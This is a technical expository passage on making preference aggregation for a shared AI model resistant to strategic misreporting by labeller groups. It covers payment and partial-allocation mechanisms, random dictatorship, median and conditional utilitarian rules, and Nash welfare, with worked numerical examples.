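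Kevin Roberts proved a stronger theorem in 1979, which *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) summarises. If there are at least three options and values can be any real numbers, payments can make a rule truthful only if the rule maximises a weighted sum of values, possibly with a fixed bonus for each option. Utilitarian training has this form, with the KL penalty as a negative bonus.

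### Fixing the highest reward at 1

These arguments all use groups whose values can vary widely. Fixing each group's highest reward at 1 restricts those values, but the model may never give the response that earns that reward, and then fixing it does little to limit how much the group stands to gain or lose.

Consider three responses, A, B and D, with baselines of zero and no KL penalty. Group 2 values them at 0.4, 1 and 0. Group 1 has one of two types:

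| Group 1's type | Rewards for A, B and D | Probability of A, truthful | Group 1's value, truthful | Group 1's value if it claims the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1, 0.2, 1 | 0.7083 | 0.7667 | 0.8667 |
| t' | 0.7, 0, 1 | 0.8333 | 0.5833 | 0.4958 |

In both cases, the rest of the probability goes to B. A group of type t gains 0.1 by claiming to be t', so the charge for t' must be at least 0.1 higher than the charge for t to prevent this. But a group of type t' gains only 0.0875 by telling the truth, so it will claim to be t if the difference exceeds 0.0875. No payment rule can therefore make both types report truthfully.

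Type t' gets A more often than the other type, even though it cares less about getting A instead of B (a gap of 0.7 against 0.8), because B is worthless to it and so it looks worse off. Counting each group's worst response as 0 doesn't fix this problem, because adding a fourth response that is worth nothing to anyone gives both types a full range from 0 to 1 and leaves both policies unchanged. A weak enough KL penalty doesn't fix it either, since it moves the policies only slightly and the two limits are 0.0125 apart.

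Payments can still make lying less attractive. If reporting t' costs 0.09375 more than reporting t, each type gains only 0.00625 by claiming to be the other. Without payments, t would gain 0.1 by lying. The smaller gain would probably be good enough in practice if these were the only two types. But a trainer needs to set charges for every possible report, and each new type adds constraints.

Aiming for less than full truthfulness without payments also has limits. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) studies items that can't be divided and considers only obvious lies, meaning those with a better best case or a better worst case than honesty. No rule that always maximises Nash welfare can avoid rewarding such lies, though utilitarian rules can.

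### A charge that works for two responses

There is an exception if the trainer knows everything about group 1 except one number. In the two-response example, suppose everyone knows that A is worth 1 to group 1, but only group 1 knows what B is worth to it. Write s for the gap between the two, so B is worth 1 − s. The Nash policy is

p = 1 − 1/(2s)

when s is at least 0.5, and p = 0 otherwise. A larger gap always leads to a higher p, so the two-type test is no obstacle.

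The charge follows from what a little more of A is worth. When the reported gap rises slightly from s, p rises by 1/(2s²) times the increase. A group whose true gap is s values extra probability of A at s per unit, so the charge should rise by s × 1/(2s²), or 1/(2s), times the increase. Adding this up from a gap of 0.5, where A first appears, gives a charge of

0.5 ln(2s).

Here is how group 1 fares when B is really worth 0.2 to it:

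| Group 1's reported value for B | Probability of A | Group 1's true value | Charge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.242 |
| 0.2 (truth) | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.235 | 0.265 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.347 | 0.253 |

The charge also equals −0.5 ln(1 − p), half the logarithmic charge that failed at the start. Group 1 in effect faces a price list for probabilities of A and picks the combination of probability and price it likes best. An honest group never ends up worse off than if the trainer had ignored it, because p = 0 is free.

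*Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) considers truthful payments in another setting where each person's type is a single number, here how much they value a single good that people divide. Payments can make people report truthfully under welfare functions between the utilitarian and Nash objectives, which give more of the good to people who value it more. Nash welfare itself divides the good equally whatever people report, so nobody has a reason to lie.

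Neither result is much use for a real model. The charge of 0.5 ln(2s) relies on the trainer knowing that A is worth exactly 1 to group 1. If the group's rewards could be 2 and 0.4 instead, no price works, and adding a response like D can have the same effect.

### Withholding a share of the value

A fixed sum of money is a large penalty for a group with little at stake and a trivial one for a group with a lot. Taking a percentage of the group's value avoids this, because the penalty grows with the stakes. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, used this idea to divide goods without any money. Applied to a shared model with equally weighted groups and baselines of zero, their partial allocation mechanism has three steps:

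1. Find the policy that maximises Nash welfare for all the groups.
2. For each group, find the policy that would maximise Nash welfare for the others if that group were absent.
3. Let each group keep only a fraction f of its value, where f is the product of the others' values under the first policy divided by their product under the second.

If group 1 is honest in the two-response example, p is 0.375 and group 2's value is 0.625. Group 2's value would be 1 without group 1, so group 1 keeps 62.5% of its own value of 0.5, or 0.3125. If group 1 instead reports a value of 0 for B, its value from the policy rises to 0.6, but group 2's falls to 0.5, so group 1 keeps half of its value, or 0.30.

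In general, what a group keeps is its own value times the product of the others' values, divided by a number that its report can't affect. The numerator is the Nash product, so the group wants the trainer to maximise the true Nash product. The trainer will do so if the group reports honestly. This holds whatever the other groups report.

Cole and colleagues point out that this is a VCG payment in logarithms. The logarithm of the value a group keeps equals the logarithm of its full value minus the loss it causes the others, measured in logarithms. Maximising a value also maximises its logarithm, so the VCG proof applies. The logarithmic charge at the start of this section failed because group 1 paid it in money, which is subtracted from the group's value rather than from the logarithm of that value.

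The payment scheme can also accommodate a KL penalty if the trainer subtracts the penalty from the sum of logarithms. The trainer then counts it with the other groups' terms, much as Sun and colleagues do in their affine maximiser payment.

### How much each group keeps

Cole and colleagues prove that every group keeps at least 1/e of its value, or about 37%. The proof is short when groups have equal weights:

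1. Compare the Nash policy for all n groups with the policy that would be best without group i. Divide each group's value under the second policy by its value under the first. These ratios add up to at most n, as in the earlier limit on what a liar can gain.
2. Group i's own ratio is at least zero, so the other n − 1 ratios add up to at most n. On average they are at most 1 + 1/(n − 1).
3. A product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. The product of the n − 1 ratios is therefore at most (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1), which is always below e.
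4. The fraction that group i keeps is 1 divided by that product, so it is more than 1/e.

In Cole and colleagues' setting, people divide goods, so someone who is absent gets nothing and the ratio in step 2 is zero. With a shared model, group i may get some value from the policy trained without it, which can only improve the bound. With two equally weighted groups, each keeps at least 50%, and with ten, each keeps at least 38.7%. If the weights differ, groups with less weight have a weaker guarantee. A group with 90% of the total weight keeps at least 77%, and one with 10% at least 38.7%.

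How much the trainer withholds depends on how much the groups disagree. In the earlier case, ten groups each have their own favourite response and all value a compromise C at 0.6. With honest reports the model always gives C, and it would still do so if any one group left. No group's presence lowers the others' values, so every group keeps its full 0.6. A group that denied liking C would still raise its value from the policy to 0.64, but the other nine would each lose a tenth of theirs. The liar would then keep only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its 0.64, which is 0.25. Without this mechanism, all ten groups could end up lying and getting 0.1 each.

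In the two-response example, ensuring honesty leaves both groups worse off than letting group 1 lie about B. Each group ends up with 0.3125, whereas the lie would have given group 1 0.6 and group 2 0.5.

For private goods, Cole and colleagues show that no truthful mechanism without payments can guarantee everyone more than (n + 1)/(2n) of their Nash value, where n is the number of people. This limit is 75% for two people and approaches 50% as n grows. The argument for two people is roughly as follows. There are 2k + 2 items, where k is large. Each person values a different item at 2k + 1 and every other item at 1. The Nash division gives each person their favourite and half of the 2k items that are neither person's favourite, so each receives a value of about 3k.

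Now suppose one of them pretends to value every item at 1. The Nash division for those reports would give this person everything except the other's favourite, so a mechanism that guarantees a fraction ρ has to give them about ρ of those items. The liar's true favourite is included, because nothing in the reports distinguishes it from the rest, so the bundle is really worth about 4ρk to the liar. To keep both people honest, the mechanism has to give each of them at least that much when they tell the truth. But the Nash division is efficient, so they can't both get more than 3k, and ρ can be at most about 3/4.

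Cole and colleagues did not determine where the true limit lies between 37% and 50% for large numbers of people. The 50% figure is for goods that people divide, so it may not apply to a shared model.

Some waste is unavoidable, though. Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing*, cites a 1990 result by Zhou that truthfulness, fairness and efficiency are incompatible when people divide goods. Brânzei and colleagues consider the waste serious enough to rule out partial allocation in many real settings. They favour the Trading Post mechanism, where each person decides how to spend a fixed budget and gets a share of each good in proportion to what they spent on it. This mechanism hands out everything, and for all concave values, every equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible Nash welfare.

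That doesn't translate well to a shared policy. The closest equivalent would let each of the ten groups allocate a tenth of the probability. Each would put its share on its favourite option, which it values at 1, rather than the compromise, which it values at 0.6, so every group would get 0.1.

### Taking the share in money

Dobzinski and colleagues propose charging the same share as a fee, so that nothing is wasted. They compare the fee to a lawyer's percentage of a client's compensation, or to rent that a shop pays as a share of its sales. In the two-response example, group 1 would pay 37.5% of its value and group 2 would pay 50%.

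They prove that percentage fees can make Nash welfare maximisation truthful in essentially any setting where values are non-negative. They also prove a counterpart to Roberts's theorem. If values can be any positive numbers and the rule uses at least three outcomes, percentage fees can make the rule truthful only if it maximises a weighted Nash product, possibly with a fixed multiplier for each outcome. In the simple case where each party either wins or loses and only its value for winning is private, both kinds of payment work for exactly the same rules, namely those under which a higher value never turns a win into a loss.

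However, the trainer has to find out what the final model is worth to each group, and can't rely on the group's own report. If group 1 divided all its reported rewards by 100, the policy would stay the same but the group's fee would fall to a hundredth. Dobzinski and colleagues suggest settings where someone can check the value, such as a licence whose holder pays a share of revenue that appears in tax returns, or a company whose management can judge what a resource is worth to each unit. It might also be possible to check the model's value to a department that sells a product built on it, but it is harder to see how anyone would verify what a better model is worth to a hospital.

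### Taking the share in access

If nobody can measure the value, the trainer can withhold part of it by limiting access to the model. To let group 1 keep 62.5% of its value, the trainer answers a random 62.5% of the group's requests and refuses the rest. The trainer doesn't need to know how much the model is worth to a group, because a group that loses 37.5% of the answers loses 37.5% of that value. This differs from the exclusion that Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin studied, which only keeps parties away from outcomes they claimed to dislike.

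The refusals have to be random. Suppose the trainer instead sets a quota of 62.5%, and half of group 1's requests matter three times as much to the group as the other half. Group 1 will use its quota on the important requests first and keep 81% of its value. It then has a reason to lie again, because it gets about 0.41 by reporting honestly and 0.45 by reporting B at 0. Cole and colleagues show that a mechanism of this kind can correct for this if the value removed by each cut is known exactly. A quota of about 42% would be right here, but the trainer would have to know which requests matter more to group 1.

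Refusing a request leaves a group with whatever it would have had without the model, which is its baseline in the bargaining sense. Random refusals therefore cut the group's gain over its baseline by the intended percentage, even if the baseline isn't zero. They also stop groups from gaining by overstating their baselines. In the two-response example without refusals, claiming a baseline of 0.4 raises group 1's true value from 0.5 to 0.7. With refusals, the policy is still worth 0.7 to group 1 when its requests are answered, but group 2's value drops to 0.375, so the trainer answers only 37.5% of group 1's requests. Group 1 ends up with 0.26 instead of the 0.31 it would get by reporting truthfully. Van Damme and Lang's result about private baselines doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that always reach an efficient deal, and refusing requests is inefficient.

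The 1/e guarantee no longer holds with this change, because the model trained for the others can leave a group worse off than its baseline. If two completely opposed groups have baselines of 0.4 and 0, each gains 0.3 from the Nash policy, but the first keeps only 30% of its gain, which is less than 1/e (about 37%).

The trainer must also measure gains from the right point. If it adds a constant of 1 to every reward, as in Zhong and colleagues' method, it calculates the fraction from the inflated rewards but withholds a share of the real ones. Group 1 would then benefit from misreporting. It would keep 87.5% of 0.40, or 0.35, if it were honest, and 72% of 0.65, or 0.47, if it doubled its reported rewards.

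As with VCG payments, for each group the trainer needs a separate policy trained without that group, and may find only an approximately optimal one. Cole and colleagues show that if every policy's Nash product is within a fraction ε of the maximum, a lie can multiply what a group keeps by at most 1/(1 − ε)². With an error of 5%, a group could gain up to 11% by lying. The trainer also has to host the model, because a group with its own copy could use it to answer all its requests.

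Misreported group sizes are a bigger weakness. Cole and colleagues have the organiser set the weights because people can't be relied on to report them honestly. With unequal weights, the mechanism raises the fraction f to the power of 1 divided by the group's weight, so claiming to be larger shifts the policy and also reduces the penalty. If group 1 claims to be twice its size, it ends up with 0.43 instead of 0.31. Registering as two separate groups raises this to 0.59, because the mechanism then treats each registration as a bystander that benefits from the other's presence, and the trainer answers 89% of each one's requests.

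## Which aggregation rules resist misreporting, and what do they give up?

A trainer who can neither charge groups nor restrict their access can still change how reports determine the policy. The rules in this section mostly resist misreporting by ignoring part of what a group could report, usually how strong its preferences are. The trainer often needs that information to find a good compromise.

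### The k-fold loss

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof training method can end up with only 1/k of the highest possible total value. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections in which voters rank the candidates and one wins. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite.

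The proof turns a training method into a voting rule:

1. Give each voter's favourite response a reward of 1, their second choice slightly less than 1 (say 0.99), and all the others almost nothing.
2. Train on these rewards and declare the chosen response the winner. A voter who gained from a false ranking would correspond to a labeller who gained from false rewards, so a strategyproof training method produces a strategyproof voting rule.
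3. By the theorem, the method either obeys one labeller or only ever chooses between the same two responses.
4. Suppose there are ten labellers and the method obeys the first, who values A at 1 and B at 0.99. The other nine value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The method chooses A, for a total of about 1, when B would have given 9.99.
5. If the method only ever chooses between two responses, all ten labellers may value both at almost nothing.

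A policy that mixes responses counts as a random voting rule, and Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that any such rule that is strategyproof must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates. Suppose each of the ten labellers has a different favourite, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. A dictator never picks the shared response, and if that response could be any of 1,000, the two-candidate rules will almost never pick it either. The total value to the labellers is again about 1, instead of the 9.9 that the shared response would give.

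This second argument has a gap in the March 2025 version of the paper. Gibbard's theorem covers rules that voters can't manipulate however strongly they feel about each candidate, but the construction includes only one set of preference strengths for each ranking. The k-fold loss therefore holds for trainers who choose one fixed response and for mixtures based only on rankings. It is less certain for policies that also depend on strength of preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues state the same limit in the version they presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

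The limit also assumes that every labeller gets the full benefit of the same policy. Partial allocation avoids the limit by answering more of some groups' requests than others'.

### Random dictatorship

The simplest strategyproof rule for a shared policy gives each group control of a fixed share of the responses. With equal shares, the policy in the two-response example picks A or B with equal probability. Group 1 gets 0.6 and group 2 gets 0.5, the same as when group 1 lies under Nash welfare. Neither group can gain by lying, because its report affects only the share it already controls.

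This rule, called random dictatorship, guarantees truthful reports and protects small groups. With ten groups, each always gets at least a tenth of its highest possible value. But every group uses its share on its favourite, even when a compromise would be better for all of them. In the earlier case of ten groups with different favourites and a compromise C worth 0.6 to each, every group gets 0.1. That is as bad as the worst outcome lying could have produced under Nash welfare training, where honest reports would have given each group 0.6.

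The loss can be even larger if the trainer doesn't cap rewards. Suppose nine groups prefer A to B by 0.1 and a tenth prefers B by 10. Under random dictatorship, the model answers A nine times in ten, which gives a lower total reward on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that without a cap, random dictatorship can fall arbitrarily far short of the utilitarian optimum.

The trainer doesn't need a separate model for each group. The researchers show that one model can reproduce the lottery's average effect, exactly or as closely as desired, by varying its answers. However, the trainer must fix the weights before seeing any reports. If the weights depend on claimed sizes, a group gains by exaggerating its size, as it does under Nash welfare.

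### Menus and votes on separate questions

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe what all strategyproof rules have in common when a group's value is a weighted sum of features of the model's behaviour. Under any such rule, each group in effect faces a menu of outcomes determined by the other groups' reports. The trainer gives the group the outcome it likes best from that menu, so the group has no reason to misreport its preferences.

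Nash welfare fails this test in the two-response example. If group 2 reports truthfully, group 1 can obtain any p from 0 to 0.5 by choosing which non-negative rewards to report. It prefers 0.5, but an honest report gets it only 0.375. Under random dictatorship, group 1 can obtain a p of either 0 or 0.5, and an honest report gets it 0.5.

The menu condition is exact, but a trainer can't tell from it how to build menus that suit every group at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has an explicit list of the rules that satisfy it, even for lotteries over a few options. They identify one large family that does, called voting by issues. Each prompt has two candidate responses, every group votes for one, and the trainer converts the votes into a probability for each response. The trainer can use a majority vote, an average or any other conversion in which an extra vote for a response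 never makes it less likely. Averaging the votes gives random dictatorship. Groups can't exaggerate because a vote doesn't record how strongly they prefer a response, and a vote on one prompt doesn't affect any other.

The drawback of averaging votes is that groups can't trade influence on one prompt for influence on another. Suppose two groups disagree on two prompts. Group 1 values getting its way at 1 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second, and group 2 has the reverse values. Averaging the votes gives each group a total of 0.55. Maximising Nash welfare lets each group have its way on the prompt it cares about more, so each gets 1.

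Ordinary pooled training is closely related to voting by issues. Suppose the model gives each response as often as the fitted choice probabilities imply, and the training prompts match those it receives in use. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its average effect is then the same as picking a random annotator for each prompt and copying their answer. The incentive to exaggerate, described earlier, lasts only until all annotators always pick the response they prefer. Pooled training is then voting by issues, and nobody can gain any more by lying.

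Wojtowicz and colleagues compared these rules using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible total in all four, because there were no cases of a few people with intense preferences opposing many with weak ones. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses did worse under random dictatorship than if the model had chosen at random, and the same was true under the utilitarian rule and pooled training. The researchers used existing answers, so the comparison shows what the rules give up but not how people would respond to them.

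### The median of the labellers' rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that works directly from comparisons. It treats a labeller's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as humour or length, and has four steps:

1. Find the weights that best fit each labeller's comparisons.
2. Build a confidence set of plausible weights for each labeller, as Zhong and colleagues do.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
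4. Score each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Using the median discourages lying. Suppose the trainer knows the weights exactly and five labellers have weights of −0.4, −0.1, −0.05, 0.2 and 0.9 on humour. The median is −0.05, so the trainer makes the model as serious as possible. The labeller at 0.9 could report 9 without moving the median, and the three who dislike humour already have what they want. The average is 0.11, so a trainer who used it would make the model funny, but the labeller at −0.4 could reverse that by reporting −1.

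This argument requires that the trainer can set each feature independently, so the average features that policies can produce must form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. The k-fold loss doesn't apply here because its construction gives each response its own feature, and those features can't be set independently. Giving one response more often means giving others less often.

Labellers can manipulate the median when the trainer uses it to choose between responses. Suppose three labellers value A at 1, 0.5 and 0, and B at 0.6, 0.3 and 1. B wins with a median of 0.6 to A's 0.5. If the first labeller, who prefers A, reports 0 for B, B's median drops to 0.3 and A wins. Real features often conflict too, since a response can't easily be both very short and very detailed.

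Even when the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the trainer has to estimate the weights. If the possible medians for humour include both positive and negative values, the cautious choice is to leave humour at a neutral level. A labeller who dislikes humour can then gain by exaggerating, which helps keep the estimated median below zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from any lie is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover every policy the trainer might choose, since a lie could lead to any of them. The March 2025 version contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how many comparisons a real model would need.

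The researchers also bound the welfare loss by the sum of two terms, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). The first term shrinks as the number of labellers grows, provided the median weight approaches the average weight. This condition is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. Suppose 60% of labellers have a weight of −0.1 on humour and 40% have a weight of 0.9. The average is 0.3, but the median is −0.1 however many labellers there are.

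The 40% in this example have no influence over humour. The median protects the outcome from one extreme labeller, but it protects minorities no more than a majority vote does. Under Nash welfare, a minority that was losing on every feature would gain weight until the trainer conceded something to it.

### The conditional utilitarian rule

Random dictatorship becomes less wasteful if groups report which responses they like, and each group's share goes to the one it likes that has the most support overall. This is the conditional utilitarian rule, which Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin analyse in *Fair mixing*. If several of these responses tie, the rule splits the group's share equally between them.

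Here is how it compares with two other rules for five equally weighted groups:

| Responses the group likes | Utilitarian | Conditional utilitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B and D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C only | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Three groups like C, and two like each of the other responses. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the last three groups therefore spend their shares on C, the first splits its share between A and D, and the second between B and D. The resulting probabilities are 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.2 for D.

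Under the conditional utilitarian rule, a group can't gain by hiding or inventing likes, because its support can only draw other groups' shares towards the responses it names. Group R gained under the Nash rule by free-riding, hiding that it liked X, but under the conditional utilitarian rule it gets 0.75 whether or not it hides this.

The rule has to give up some efficiency, because no rule for likes and dislikes can be efficient, strategyproof and fair at once. In the table, the trainer could move the probability on A and B to C and D, which would raise the last group's value to 0.7 without changing any other group's value. No such improvement is ever possible under the Nash rule.

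A more serious problem for language models is that a group may like two responses to different degrees. If all ten groups in the compromise example say they like both C and their own favourite, C gets all the probability and each group gets 0.6. If one group denies liking C, its tenth of the probability goes to its favourite and it gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. This is the same gain as under Nash welfare, and if every group denies liking C, each again ends up with 0.1. The rule is strategyproof only for groups that consider all the responses they like equally good.

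### Limiting what a group can reach

Kim and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. They also assume the trainer has only pooled comparisons, with no record of which group made them. This rules out random dictatorship, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. If half the evaluators rank the responses A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them C, A, B and the other half B, A, C, so the trainer can't tell whether half the evaluators like A best or none do.

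Pooled comparisons put an upper limit on the share of evaluators who can rank a given response first. If some other response beats A in 70% of comparisons, at most 30% of evaluators can rank A first. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for each response from its worst result against any other, and make the response's probability proportional to the limit. With only two responses, this is the same as random dictatorship.

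They call their guarantee population-bounded manipulability. If a share w of evaluators has the same favourite, no false ranking by that group can raise the favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2. This caps the final probability, not the increase, and it is loose for small groups, since 10% of the evaluators could in principle reach 55%. The researchers also prove a tighter cap that depends on the comparisons. It implies that if a response loses or ties at least one pairwise contest, and no more than half the evaluators rank it first, those who do can't push its probability above 50%.

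A group can still gain by ranking a compromise last. Suppose one group ranks the responses A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, and each group values its first choice at 1 and its last at 0. Each response has a limit of 50%, so each gets a probability of 1/3. If the first group instead reports A, B, C, then C never beats B and drops out, leaving A and B with 1/2 each. The lie benefits the first group if it values C at less than 0.5. If both groups value C at 0.6, the lie lowers the first group's value from about 0.53 to 0.5. With honest reports, Nash welfare training would always choose C in that case, giving both groups 0.6.

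Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured how much a group could raise the probability of its favourite film by misreporting:

| Method | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.061 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 0.012 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule, slightly tilted towards majorities | 0.0009 |

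Without the tilt, every film got at least 49% of the probability its share of first-place rankings would justify. The other two methods gave some people's favourites no probability. But people preferred the rule's recommendation to a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated preferences between ten colours. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's 62% of the time, compared with 86% for direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The rule again gave minorities more, though the worst-served group got only 9% of its proportional share. The methods differed much less on a set of general instructions. Kim and colleagues did not measure manipulation in the language models, so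 the evidence that their rule discourages lying comes only from the films.

### Bargaining from directions

Gupta and colleagues discard the size of preferences in a different way. Their mediator starts from a proposal and asks each party which direction it would most like to move in. The next proposal moves in all these directions at once, giving more weight to parties that are further from their favourite outcomes. The process stops when the weighted directions cancel out.

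In their earlier example, two parties with costs of x² and (x − 1)² choose a number x, and the first can shift the Nash solution by misreporting the shape of its cost function. Under the direction-based rule, every cost function that rises steadily with x gives the same direction, so the answer stays at 0.5. The researchers also simulated ten agents arranging themselves on a plane. Squaring the costs of five agents, while keeping the signs, shifted the Nash solution in favour of those five, but not the direction-based solution.

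A group can still gain by reporting false directions. Suppose two groups choose the typical length of a model's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On a single scale, the weighted directions cancel at the average of the groups' favourites, so if the favourites are 0 and 0.6, the mediator settles on 0.3. The second group can claim to want longer answers all the way up to 1, which makes 1 look like its favourite and moves the result to 0.5, closer to its true favourite. With an odd number of groups, the mediator could prevent this by choosing the median favourite, since a group can't pull the median towards itself by overstating its position.

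If each group wants only A or only B, its favourite is already at one end of the scale, so it cannot overstate its preference. The rule then sets the probability of A to the share of groups that prefer it, which protects small groups as well as random dictatorship does.

Gupta and colleagues prove that their rule converges to an efficient outcome if each party's loss grows at a steadily increasing rate as the outcome moves away from its favourite. In model training, a group's value changes linearly with the probabilities of the responses, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to mixtures of responses.

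### Nine groups against one

A case with a small minority shows what some of these rules cost. Nine groups value A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.6, and a tenth values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. All have equal weight and report truthfully, there is no KL penalty, and baselines are zero:

| Rule | Policy | Each of the nine | The tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | always A | 1 | 0 |
| Highest median reward | always A | 1 | 0 |
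| Nash welfare | 75% A, 25% C | 0.90 | 0.150 |
| Random dictatorship | 90% A, 10% B | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 82% A, 9% B, 9% C | 0.87 | 0.145 |

Random dictatorship gives the nine groups exactly what Nash welfare does but gives the tenth a third less, because it never uses the compromise, C. Kim and colleagues' rule uses C a little, which almost makes up the tenth group's loss, but it gives the other nine less than Nash welfare does. Both rules are therefore inefficient here. The median is efficient but, like the utilitarian rule, gives the minority nothing.

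The advantage of Nash welfare depends on the groups reporting their value for C honestly. If one of the nine groups reports that C is worthless, that group's true value rises from 0.90 to about 0.92, and the tenth group's falls from 0.15 to about 0.13. If all nine do so, the trained policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the same as under random dictatorship. The nine groups then get 0.90, as they would have with honest reports, and the tenth gets 0.10, a third less than it would have.
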